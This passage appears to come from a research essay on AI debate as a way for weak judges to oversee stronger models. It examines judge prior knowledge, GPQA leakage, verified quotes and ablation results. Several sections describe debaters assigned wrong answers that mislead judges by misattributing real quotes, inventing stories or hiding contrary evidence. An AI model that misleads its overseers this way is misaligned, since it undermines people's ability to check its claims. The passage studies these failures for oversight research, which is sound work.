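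The team member answered that leakage "clearly can't be having a large effect", because accuracy was not near 100% for any method. There must have been questions the judge had not memorized, and memory cannot explain why debate failed to help with those.

In the simple model, debate raises the judge's accuracy by (1 − *k*)(*d* − ½), where *k* is the share of questions the judge already knows and *d* is its accuracy after debate on the rest. This gain is zero only if the judge knows every answer or debate is useless on the questions it does not know. Leakage that affects every method equally also can't reverse their order. Such leakage does little harm if the only question is which method is better and there is enough data.

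The size of the measured gain is proportional to (1 − *k*), which equals 2(1 − *b*) because *k* = 2*b* − 1. Judge knowledge therefore removes half of the gain at a blind score of 75% and four-fifths at 90%.

A smaller gain is harder to detect. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions for each task. Suppose debate raises the accuracy of a judge without prior knowledge from 50% to 65%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 12 points, so the gain is just large enough to detect. If the judge already knows half the answers, the scores become 75% and 82.5%. The 7.5-point difference is then smaller than its margin of error, about 10 points, and would probably not be statistically significant. Pooling the five text-only tasks without a hidden article gives 640 questions and a margin of 4 or 5 points, which is enough to detect this gain. But a gain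 of 8 points, reduced to 4 by the judge's knowledge, could still go undetected.

Partial knowledge can produce a measured effect of exactly zero if debate makes the judge doubt answers it knew. Suppose the judge knows half the answers but abandons 15% of those after reading a debate, and *d* is 65%. Overall accuracy gains 7.5 points from the questions the judge did not know and loses 7.5 points from the ones it did, so blind and debate accuracy are both 75%. The overall effect is zero even though debate helped on the unmemorized questions and no score is near 100%. The argument in the comment thread overlooks this possibility.

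Some evidence suggests that debate can lead language-model judges to abandon correct answers. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in Carro and colleagues' study, its accuracy fell from 85.26% before the debate to 78.95% afterwards. The drop might be chance (p = 0.068), but if it is real, the model abandoned at least 7% of its correct answers. Dan Valentine, a co-author of Khan and colleagues' paper, recalled that in a few weeks of experiments before they turned to QuALITY, debate mostly lowered accuracy where the judge already did very well unaided. Valentine also recalled that where the judge did poorly, the debaters were not capable enough to make valid arguments either.

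Elasky and colleagues offer a possible mechanism from experiments on code and logic problems, in which one model proposes an answer and another criticizes it. In the two pairings where debate had no effect, judges checked the work far less often after a critic had responded. They took the critic's disagreement as evidence instead of verifying it. The critics in these pairings were also about as good as the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so their criticism could add little to what the judges already knew.

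These effects can occur without leaked test questions. On a mathematics problem with nothing hidden, a capable judge may work out the answer itself, and *k* then measures its ability. These effects also don't establish that prior knowledge caused DeepMind's null results. The team member suspected that the prompts mattered more than leakage, and Shah and colleagues thought that the debaters' arguments were quite good but that the models were bad at judging them. A bad judge might learn nothing from the debate, or it might correct some of its answers and abandon as many that were right. Overall accuracy would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing the judge's answers to each question before and after the debate.

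## Expert science questions and the leaked explanation

Prior knowledge would be much less of a problem if researchers had questions that the judge couldn't answer. The best models now answer nearly all of the hardest questions in GPQA, which had seemed to meet this need. The version that Kenton and colleagues adapted for hidden-text debate has a different flaw, because its hidden text explains the correct answer.

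### Why GPQA looked like a better test

GPQA has 448 questions with four options each, so random guessing gives 25%. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% without the questions they later identified as flawed. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with web access.

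A QuALITY judge could catch up by reading the story, but a non-expert judge on GPQA can't catch up so easily. Bowman says the questions generally require difficult concepts and "tradecraft that isn't generally written down". The non-expert would have to rely on the debaters, much as a supervisor would have to rely on an AI system that knows more science.

Models were weak too. GPT-4 scored 39% when the dataset came out, so a model of that generation could plausibly play the ignorant judge.

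Researchers now mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The human scores of 65% and 34% often appear next to Diamond results, but they cannot be scores on Diamond, since its creators kept only questions that both experts got right. Kenton and colleagues used the full dataset for their debates, including questions on which the experts disagreed with the official answer. If the official answer is wrong, a judge who picks the right one after a good debate counts as mistaken.

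### What near-perfect scores leave to measure

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 96.3%, in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. In September 2026, Vals AI's ranking, *GPQA Diamond*, had three models between 94.7% and 95.5%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have stopped distinguishing them.

Debate experiments use two options, so these four-option scores need converting. The conversion assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. A model that scores *s* with four options then knows a share *k* = (*s* − ¼) / ¾ of the answers, and would score (1 + *k*)/2 as a blind judge with two options. The table applies this to GPT-4, to GPT-6 Astra and to two versions of GPT-5.1 that *VeRA* (2026), a study of automatically generated test questions, tested on Diamond.

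| Judge | Score with four options | Implied blind score with two | Most that debate could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 59% | 41 points |
| GPT-5.1, chat version | 69.9% | 80% | 20 points |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 86.4% | 91% | 9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 97.5% | 2.5 points |

With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, a perfect debate would correct about 5 of the 198 answers. An experiment of this size could not reliably distinguish that improvement from chance, and some of the five might be errors in the answer key.

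The implied blind scores are probably too low for a judge with partial knowledge. Suppose a judge can always rule out two of the three wrong options and then guesses between the remaining two. It scores 50% on four-option questions, from which the formula implies a score of 67% with two options. But if the experimenter picks the one wrong option at random, as Kenton and colleagues did, the judge can rule it out two times out of three, so its actual blind score is 83%.

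Researchers who want a judge with room to improve therefore need a model that is old, small or unable to reason at length. Choosing a cheaper current model may not be enough, since Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, scores 95.3% on Diamond. The judge also has to be capable enough to benefit from debate. The weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, Google's small Gemma 7B model, did no better with debate than when answering blind, even when the debaters had a text to quote. Khan and colleagues recommend a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo, because trivial features of an argument easily mislead weaker ones. A suitable judge has to be poor at science but good at following a dispute about it, and newer models tend to be better at both.

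### Memory or skill

A judge can answer GPQA's chemistry questions without the debate if it has memorized them or if it has learned graduate chemistry. Its blind score may be identical in either case. New questions would stop a judge from relying on memorized answers, but a judge that has learned the chemistry would need harder ones. Memorization also affects the debaters, because a model that remembers an answer without knowing why it is correct will have trouble defending it.

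To keep the questions out of training data, GPQA's creators published the dataset with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove any document containing it. They also asked users not to post the questions online in readable form. Both measures depend on other people's cooperation, and the string doesn't help developers find a forum post that copies a question without it. Evaluation records are another possible source of leaks. The research group Epoch AI publishes the prompt, response and score for each question in its tests, including GPQA Diamond, and tries to keep bots away from these logs.

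Outsiders can't establish that a closed model has never seen the questions. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose letting anyone who reports a score enter "unknown" for contamination, which is usually the honest entry for closed models on GPQA. They also note that keeping a test private only prevents leaks of the questions. A model may still have read the sources behind a question or learned the pattern that such questions follow. They count this as contamination only if it lets the model succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure. By that standard, learning chemistry from papers is legitimate, but it makes a model just as unsuitable for the role of ignorant judge as contamination does.

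Leaks can also happen during the experiment. An experimenter might give the debaters web access so that they know more than the judge. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes cases of models finding the test's name, the source of a question or the answer itself while searching the web. A debater that found the answer could present it to the judge as the result of research.

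Several tests help to distinguish memory from skill, though each has gaps.

Shuffling the options is the simplest check for memorization. It can detect a model that has memorized the letter "C", but not one that has memorized the wording of the correct option. Debate experiments reduce the options to two and usually randomize their order anyway, so remembering a letter would help little.

Rewording the question goes further. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic and applies it to a mathematics test. A model that relies on memory may fail when the wording changes but the meaning does not. It may also keep giving the old answer when a small edit changes the correct one, whereas a model that works the problem out should adapt.

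*VeRA* provides the most direct figures on GPQA. Its pipeline turned the 198 Diamond questions into 871 variants, and 16 models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. The largest drop for any model was 2.3 points. These results are evidence against heavy reliance on exact wording, but *VeRA* does not use them as a test of familiarity. Language models, rather than a program or human experts, checked the variants' answers. A model that had memorized the fact behind a question could still do well on a variant that depends on the same fact.

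Another test shows the model only the answer options, without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA's creators took explicit steps to prevent models from succeeding this way. SuperGPQA, a larger successor written with the help of language models, is easier to answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on only its options, and the model scored 34%, against 10% for random guessing. This result does not show how well a model would score on GPQA without the questions.

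A high score from the options alone would not prove that a model had memorized the questions. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the reasoning of models that had to answer without seeing the question. The models often tried to reconstruct it. On a set of school science questions, their reconstructions matched the real question 83% of the time when they chose correctly and 9% of the time when they chose wrongly. None of the reconstructions repeated the original exactly, which suggests inference more than recall, although the researchers could not rule out leakage.

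One can also search the web for the questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automated this search and found 47% of TruthfulQA online. TruthfulQA is another dataset in Kenton and colleagues' debate study. Models tended to score higher on questions that appeared online. The audit included SuperGPQA but not GPQA. Even if it had included GPQA and found none of its questions online, that would have been weak evidence that they weren't there, because the automated search missed many questions that human annotators could find.

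Newly written questions are the strongest test of whether a model has memorized answers. If a model does much worse on them than on GPQA, and experts and non-experts find the two sets equally hard, memory is a likely reason. Writing them means repeating much of the work that went into GPQA, but without such a comparison it is uncertain how much of a high GPQA score comes from memory. A blind score is still enough to rule out a judge that already knows most of the answers.

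### A source text that explains the answer

In the closed version of GPQA that Kenton and colleagues used, the judge and the debaters have the same information. In GPQA-extractive, only the debaters receive the expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer, and they can support their arguments with verified quotes from it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this makes GPQA "much simpler", but they considered it hard enough for the models of 2024 and wanted to compare the two versions directly.

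An invented example, easier than a real GPQA question, shows the problem. The question asks what forms when (S)-2-bromobutane reacts with sodium azide in a suitable solvent. R and S are labels for mirror-image forms of a molecule. The correct option is (R)-2-azidobutane, and the wrong one is (S)-2-azidobutane. The expert's explanation reads:

> The azide attacks the carbon from the side opposite the bromine. This inverts the arrangement around the carbon, so the product is (R)-2-azidobutane. Students often assume that the arrangement stays the same and answer (S)-2-azidobutane.

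Alice, who has the correct answer, quotes the second sentence, and the software verifies it. The judge can then answer without knowing any chemistry by finding the option that contains the same name as the verified sentence, which a simple text search could do.

Bob has to defend the other option with almost no evidence. The first sentence names no product. Bob could quote only the words "the arrangement stays the same" from the third, and the software would verify them, but Alice can answer by quoting the whole sentence. Bob could also make a chemical argument without quotes, but Kenton and colleagues tell the debaters that verified quotes are crucial and that they should point out when an opponent has none. Alice can therefore use both her own quote and Bob's lack of one to persuade the judge.

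The stories in QuALITY were written long before the questions about them, so a story often contains material for both sides. In the debate about Teena and Eddie, the debater with the wrong answer could quote several real passages of Eddie's physics. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly for this reason. An expert's explanation, by contrast, is written to justify one answer, and it mentions the others, if at all, mainly to reject them.

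Bob can also tell from the explanation which side is wrong. Khan and colleagues advise against telling a debater that its answer is incorrect, because models trained to be honest are then more likely to concede. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would be right every time, but the method would be useless for questions whose answers nobody knows. Kenton and colleagues give both debaters the same kind of instructions and do not say who is right, but any debater who understands the explanation can work it out.

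Some simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a blind judge scores 55%, that 60% of the explanations contain a sentence naming the answer, and that the correct debater always quotes it. On the other questions, suppose that debate does not help at all. The judge's accuracy after debate is

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 55% = 82%.

Debate appears to add 27 points, about as much as in Khan and colleagues' QuALITY experiment, although the judge never weighed the arguments against each other. These numbers are illustrative, since the actual share of explanations with such a sentence would have to be counted.

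The leak would raise the consultancy score too, because a consultant arguing for the correct answer can quote the decisive sentence, while one arguing for the wrong answer has nothing similar to quote when the judge asks for evidence. The leak should therefore inflate debate's gain over the blind judge more than its lead over consultancy.

The leaked explanation also changes what the upper reference point means. On GPQA-extractive, the judge with the text reads something close to an answer key, whereas on QuALITY that judge has to read a long story and work out the answer. The gap recovered on GPQA-extractive therefore mostly measures how much of the key reaches the judge.

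### Comparing the two versions

In their main results, Kenton and colleagues group GPQA-extractive with the other hidden-text tasks, and the closed version with the text-only tasks that have no hidden text. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares how each judge did with debate and when answering alone.

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
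| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

But the two groups contain different datasets, so the table can't show how much the explanations contributed to the better results with hidden text. Comparing GPQA with GPQA-extractive would give a better estimate, because the questions come from the same dataset and the main difference is the explanation.

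Kenton and colleagues chart the results for each task, but comparing debate's gain on GPQA-extractive with its gain on the other version has limited statistical power. With 128 questions per task, and if the scores are treated as independent, the difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 16 points. And a larger gain on GPQA-extractive would show only that the explanation helped, not whether the judge followed the debaters' reasoning or read the answer in a quote.

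The same ambiguity affects another finding by Kenton and colleagues. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate on the hidden-text tasks, but debater strength mattered much less on the closed tasks. They suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when they can't see the evidence. But on GPQA-extractive, a stronger debater may simply be better at finding the sentence that reveals the answer.

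### Debaters who know and a judge who does not

Debating GPQA without the explanations would be cleaner, and Khan and colleagues tried this before they settled on QuALITY. Debate had mostly not helped GPT-4 on questions it could already answer well, and they suspected that debate would help more where the judge knew less. But on GPQA they found that the debaters "lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive argument". They describe this as anecdotal and report no scores, but it is what one would expect, since the same lack of knowledge that made GPT-4 a suitable judge kept it from being a good debater.

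Debate can supply missing knowledge only on questions where the debaters know the answer and the judge does not. If the debaters know a share *a* of the answers, including everything the judge knows, and the judge knows a share *k*, these questions make up a share *a* − *k* of the total. When the same model plays every role, *a* equals *k* and there are no such questions, though debate might still help the judge reason better. GPQA-extractive raises *a* to nearly 1 by giving the debaters an explanation of every answer.

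In 2023 Bowman expected that full demonstrations on GPQA would have to wait for better language models, and models strong enough to be the debaters now exist. By the same conversion as before, GPT-6 Astra can answer about 95% of the Diamond questions without guessing, and GPT-4 about 19%. With GPT-6 Astra as debater and GPT-4 as judge, roughly three-quarters of the questions would be ones that the debaters could answer and the judge could only guess at, and the debaters would not need a supplied explanation.

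The judge still has no way to check what it hears. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer can invent a story in which it is right. In the azide example, a capable Bob could describe a plausible mechanism that leaves the arrangement unchanged, and a judge who knows no chemistry might find it as convincing as Alice's. The expert's explanation prevents this by giving the answer away. A textbook chapter written for another purpose would be a fairer source, because both sides could quote real chemistry from it and the judge would still have to work out how it applies. Khan and colleagues leave open how well debate would work if debaters had to take their evidence from published literature.

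## Verified quotes as a route to the answer

In a hidden-text debate, the judge learns about the story from two debaters, at least one of whom defends a wrong answer. Verified quotes are the only part of the transcript that a debater cannot make up, because software checks them against the text. A judge might therefore pick the right answer from the quotes and pay little attention to the arguments.

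### How the software checks a quote

Khan and colleagues have debaters put a tag around each passage they quote. Software removes punctuation and capitalization from the quote and the story, then searches the story for an exact match. It labels the quote verified if it finds one and unverified if it doesn't. A quote without the tag gets no label, and the judge is told to treat it as unverified. Human judges see verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

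A quote fails the check if even one word is wrong. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, which used a similar check, an honest copying mistake got the same label as an invented quote. But Khan and colleagues' software ignores punctuation, so a debater could turn a character's question into a statement and still get the verified label. A debater can also start a quote halfway through a sentence. If a story contained the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain was a thief", the words "the captain was a thief" would pass.

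Kenton and colleagues use nearly the same tool but ask for "passages" instead of "quotes". When they asked for quotes, the models looked for lines of dialogue and found nothing to use in articles without characters.

The labels help only if the judge takes them into account, and at first language models did not. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by editing finished transcripts, for example by relabeling one debater's verified quotes as unverified. With the original instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater's quotes they relabeled. After they rewrote the instructions to stress the labels, accuracy was high when the wrong debater's quotes were relabeled and low when the correct debater's were. The debaters' words were the same in both cases, so the labels alone can change many verdicts.

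### What the label leaves unchecked

A verified label means that the quoted words appear in the story. The software does not check who says them, whether they answer the question, or what the debater has left out.

Khan and colleagues print one failed debate in which the correct answer depends on who is speaking. The question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are both aliens who tell each other why they have come to Earth. Paul is looking for meat, including human flesh, while the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The correct answer is that Paul is looking for a source of protein, and the distractor is that he is scouting for tourists.

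Debater B, defending the distractor, quoted the narrator's line about "scouting the place for thrill tourists" but attributed it to Paul. The software verified the line because it is in the story. Debater A twice objected, correctly, that the narrator says it. The human judge could not tell who was right, since no quote contained a phrase like "said Paul", and chose B with 55% confidence. The judge's explanation mentions that B's statement was highlighted as a quote, so the highlighting seems to have made the judge more willing to believe B about the speaker, which the software had not checked.

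A could have won with a better quote. Right after the narrator's line, Paul frowns and objects that such wars "could spoil an awful lot of good meat". Khan and colleagues partly blame the word limit, but the whole exchange is about 90 words and would have fit in one of A's 150-word turns. Instead, A quoted the same line about meat in all three rounds.

The labels can also favor the wrong side directly. In one debate from Anthropic's experiment, the question is whether Dan took Blote to a time machine factory or a prison, and the correct answer is a prison. The debater arguing for the factory had verified quotes in which the two find a company called "Time, Incorporated" in a directory and fly toward a building. The debater arguing for the prison quoted the decisive passage, in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and their machine passes through a barred door. The software marked this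 passage unverified, presumably because of a small copying error, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotes.

Judges sometimes notice that a genuine quote does not support the claim attached to it. In one of Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the consultant had to argue that a man named Conners was upset because a senator had scolded him over an employee's conduct. The consultant quoted Conners scolding the employee for getting a senator's secretary drunk. The human judge asked for evidence that the senator had ever confronted Conners, and the consultant conceded that the text described no such scene. The judge then chose the correct answer with 85% confidence. The judge reasoned carefully, but comparing a quote with an answer option is a different skill from weighing two opposed arguments.

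### When quotes amount to the text

If debaters can quote without limit, they can show the judge the whole text. Debate would then appear to close the entire gap between judges with and without the text, even though the arguments might have contributed nothing. Kenton and colleagues found that all their judges, including the weakest, did best on the hidden-text tasks when they could read the article. Longer quotations should therefore tend to raise the score regardless of the quality of the debate.

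Anthropic's experiment set no limit on quoting. The researchers would have penalized the debaters if the amount of quoted text had risen sharply, but it stayed roughly constant during training. The debate judge's improvement from 73.1% to 77.7% therefore probably did not come from more quoted text. It may have come from better quotes, since a reading of about 30 debates suggested that the debaters were learning to find the best evidence for their side.

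Even when the amount of quotation is constant, the quotes can reveal a lot about the answer. One of Anthropic's debates is about a magazine article on how a president could hide an affair. The correct option describes a plan in which the woman goes to an aide's hotel room and enters the president's room through a connecting door. The debater defending it quoted about 160 words from the article, including its description of the two rooms and the woman's visit. That is more than Khan and colleagues let their debaters write in a whole turn. A judge could match the quotes to the option without reading the argument.

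Khan and colleagues limit the whole transcript, including arguments, to 900 words. Their stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words, so even a transcript made entirely of quotes would cover less than a fifth of a typical story. The limit stops debaters from quoting the whole story, but they know the question and can still quote the sentence that reveals the answer, since a single sentence fits within any reasonable limit.

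### Quotes without arguments, and arguments without quotes

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes contribute by running an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what changes. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, and the debaters and consultants again submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts. They could only quote in one version, only argue in another, and do both in the third, as in the main experiment.

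The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in debate and in consultancy.

Khan and colleagues explain the result by what the debater defending the wrong answer can do in each version. If debaters can only argue, that debater can lie about the story, and the judge cannot check. Allowing only quotes limits the debater to the story's text, which usually supports the correct answer better. Adding arguments to the quotes lets the debater reinterpret them.

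The Tangier debate shows that arguments can also help the correct side. Without arguments, B could not have claimed that Paul was the one scouting for tourists, but A could not have objected either, and the judge would have had to guess who said what. The ablation implies that, on average, misleading arguments hurt this judge more than honest ones helped.

The consultancy result is especially informative because a consultant has no opponent. The judge sees only one set of quotes and has to assess how well it fits the assigned answer. Quotes alone still helped the judge tell correct consultants from incorrect ones. So some of what a judge learns from quotes comes from correct answers usually having better supporting passages, which does not depend on debate.

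This result may not hold for human judges, because all the judges were GPT-4-Turbo and people may handle arguments differently. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments partly because people find a mixture of quotes and arguments more natural to read. Some of the advantage may also have come from extra evidence. A debater who does not argue has more room to quote, and if the debaters used that room, the judge saw more of the story.

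### What human judges relied on

After the fourth of their ten experiments with people, Khan and colleagues sent their 21 judges a questionnaire, and 16 replied. Thirteen of them (81%) said they mostly relied on quotes when deciding. Even if none of the five who didn't reply relied mostly on quotes, the 13 would still make up 62% of all the judges.

People are not always right about what influenced them, and other answers suggest the judges relied on more than the quotes. None of the judges said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. If a single quote had usually been enough, more of them should have been able to decide early. But later rounds bring new quotes as well as rebuttals, so these answers do not show which of the two the judges were waiting for.

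Khan and colleagues also studied all 161 wrong verdicts in their main human experiment, reading the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. They could assign several causes to each error, and the table gives the most common causes for debates.

| Contributing cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The correct debater chose poor quotes | 67% |
| The correct debater did not respond adequately to the opponent | 26% |
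| Quotes could not easily show that the answer was correct | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |

In many of these debates, the story contained a line that proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent, but the correct debater never used it. Other correct debaters repeated quotes instead of finding new ones, as A did in the Tangier debate. Poor quotes contributed to errors more than twice as often as poor responses to the opponent did.

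Hindsight may have inflated the 67%, because researchers who know the answer and have the story in front of them can often find a better quote than the one that failed. But the figure and the ablation, which used a different kind of judge and a different method, are together good evidence that success in these debates depended largely on finding the right passage.

### Would a real supervisor have such a tool?

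Kenton and colleagues conclude from the ablation that quote verification, rather than argument, seems to contribute most to the judge's accuracy on QuALITY. They add that verifying quotes this way may be unrealistic for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They consider the judge's handicap in these experiments artificial because the judge only lacks access to a text. Future systems will probably also be better at mathematics, logical reasoning and creative work, and a judge cannot make up for those differences by reading quotes.

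Quote matching works on QuALITY because each question has one fixed text that contains the answer and that everybody accepts as the authority. An AI system that proposes a new drug molecule has no such text. It could quote published papers, and software could confirm that the words appear in them, but the papers may be wrong or disagree, and none of them will state that the new molecule works. Khan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. A stronger model may have learned things in training that it can't easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify.

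Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which there was no hidden text to quote and their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer. Half were about logic puzzles from a dataset called PrOntoQA. In 11 of these 12, the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Because the sample includes only debates the judge got wrong, it doesn't show how often this happens. But it does show that a good rebuttal can fail to persuade a fairly capable judge when no quote backs it up.

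### The case for checkable evidence

Khan and colleagues argue that debate needs verification because it stops the debater with the wrong answer from inventing a story. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on checkable evidence, though the tools will vary by field. Debaters might quote trusted sources or data, use simulators in mathematics, or point to experimental results in physics.

The original proposal had the same requirement. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to reveal small parts of material too large for the judge to take in, such as an enormous image or the whole internet. They noted that this only works if what the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. If this is right, a hidden-text debate without verified quotes would be hopeless, and its failure would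 not be evidence against debate.

Irving and colleagues also describe a game that suggests a judge might need to verify very little. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice, who is honest, says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit this, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there would then be more green above or below it. The argument continues until it comes down to a pixel that Bob cannot explain away, and Alice reveals it.

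Most claims in this game never need checking. If Alice lied about the color of a pixel, Bob could reveal that pixel and win, so by not revealing it he in effect admits that she is telling the truth. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but ran no formal experiment with it.

If debates with AI systems narrowed to one disputed point, a supervisor would only need a way to settle that point, perhaps by running a single experiment on a drug molecule, rather than a searchable text containing the answer. This is the best answer to the objection that verification is unrealistic. However, the QuALITY experiments provide little evidence for it, because their debaters can quote in every round and never have to narrow the dispute to one checkable point.

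### Choosing evidence as a form of debate

Another reply to Kenton and colleagues is that choosing evidence against an opponent is already debate, even if nobody argues. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters could do almost nothing except choose evidence.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognize digits from four or six random pixels from the digit's strokes. They then kept the judge fixed while an honest agent and a liar took turns revealing such pixels. A search program chose the agents' moves by playing out 10,000 possible continuations and checking the judge's output for each.

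In one version, the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and the judge only decided which of the two claimed digits fit the pixels better. In the other, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge named any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest agent wins, no commitment | Honest agent wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
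| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's summary gives the results with a committed liar, but comparing them with the random-pixel results is not quite fair. The judge chooses between two digits in these debates, rather than among ten as with random pixels, which makes the judge's task easier. The scoring makes it harder for the honest debater to win, because Irving and colleagues tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

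The version without a commitment allows a better comparison, since the judge considers all ten digits with or without debate. Debate adds 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six. The liar chose half of those pixels to mislead the judge, so the judge did better with three helpful pixels and three misleading ones than with six random ones. The judge received no statements from the agents except the digits they claimed in one version.

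By this standard, the quotes-only version of Khan and colleagues' experiment is still a debate, because two opponents reveal verified quotes from a text the judge can't see, and the judge decides which answer the quotes fit. The judge's high accuracy can therefore count as a success for debate in its 2018 form.

No single pixel identifies a digit, so the judge in the 2018 experiment has to combine several pieces of weak evidence that opponents chose for opposite reasons. With quotes, the judge can skip this step when a single sentence answers the question outright. The experiment is therefore a better parallel for questions whose answers depend on several passages than for questions that one quote can answer.

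Errors in consultancy also suggest that an opponent helps bring out evidence. In Khan and colleagues' analysis, 74% of wrong consultancy verdicts involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a later paper about people questioning a single model, attributes many human errors in earlier consultancy experiments to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

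Judges asked consultants for contrary evidence. When none came, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it did not exist. In a debate, the absence of a contrary quote is stronger evidence that none exists, because an opponent who had found one would have used it. How much stronger depends on how well the opponent searches the story. In many of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct debater had missed the best quote.

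### Which claims the ablation weakens

The ablation most clearly weakens the claim that judges do well in hidden-text debates because they weigh arguments well. GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate when it saw no arguments. Its 76% accuracy in the main experiment is therefore poor evidence that it can tell a sound argument from a misleading one.

The result also affects how to interpret the finding that more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues take that finding to suggest that training models to win debates may lead to more truthful outcomes. But their stronger debaters also tended to use more and longer verified quotes. The software labeled the quotes in each draft before another model picked the most persuasive draft, so choosing for persuasiveness partly meant choosing for verified evidence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from searching the story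 better, a useful skill that may not help with a question that has no text to search.

In terms of complexity theory, a quote that answers the question is like the evidence for the answer to an NP problem, which a single agent can provide. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for harder questions, where a piece of evidence may have a flaw, the objection to it may also have a flaw, and so on. The Tangier question requires one objection, because the line about tourists is misleading until somebody shows how Paul reacts to it. Success on questions that one quote settles is not evidence that judges can follow longer chains of objections, because those questions don't require any.

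The ablation is consistent with the more modest claim that a judge can learn the right answer about a text it has not read from models it has no reason to trust, as long as it can check their quotes. The opponent may still be necessary, because two opposing debaters chose the quotes even in the debates with quotes alone. The ablation also does not show how much people gain from arguments. Human judges were right in 88% of the debates in the main experiment, compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo, possibly because misleading arguments did them less harm.

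## What the arguments add once the evidence is held fixed

GPT-4-Turbo judged QuALITY debates most accurately when it saw only the quotes. Two opponents still chose those quotes, and the experiment used only one judge model, so it is unclear what an exchange of arguments adds for other judges and questions. Some researchers have tested this by stopping the debaters from answering each other while still giving the judge evidence for both sides. Others have shown the judge the whole problem, so the debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal and can help only by arguing.

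### Two cases without an exchange

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to win hidden-text debates on QuALITY. Each debater wrote an opening speech, then a second speech after reading the opponent's opening. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts, because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy on 433 questions. The figures are averages over models from different stages of training.

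| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who defends one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate readings, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side (double consultancy) | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate beats a single consultant by 9 points. Showing the judge a case for each answer adds 4 points, even when the judge never sees the two cases together, and letting the judge compare them side by side adds another 3. These 7 points don't require either side to read the other's speeches, so refutation explains at most a small part of debate's lead over consultancy in this experiment.

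Even the last 2 points of debate's lead may come from better quotation. The debaters were trained to win debates and the consultants to persuade a judge with no opponent, and this changed how they quoted the story. By the end of training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words as at the start. The consultants tended to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The evidence was therefore not quite the same in the two conditions.

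Debate's lead over double consultancy was larger on hard questions than on easy ones. Arnesen and colleagues called a question easy if an early version of the debater chose the correct answer when it could pick which side to defend. On easy questions, the two methods were nearly equal, at 82.5% for debate and 82.2% for double consultancy. On hard ones, debate led by 65.7% to 62.0%. If the exchange helps, it should help most where neither side has an obviously better case. But only about 150 questions were hard, and the difference in quotation could explain this gap too.

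### Shorter debates

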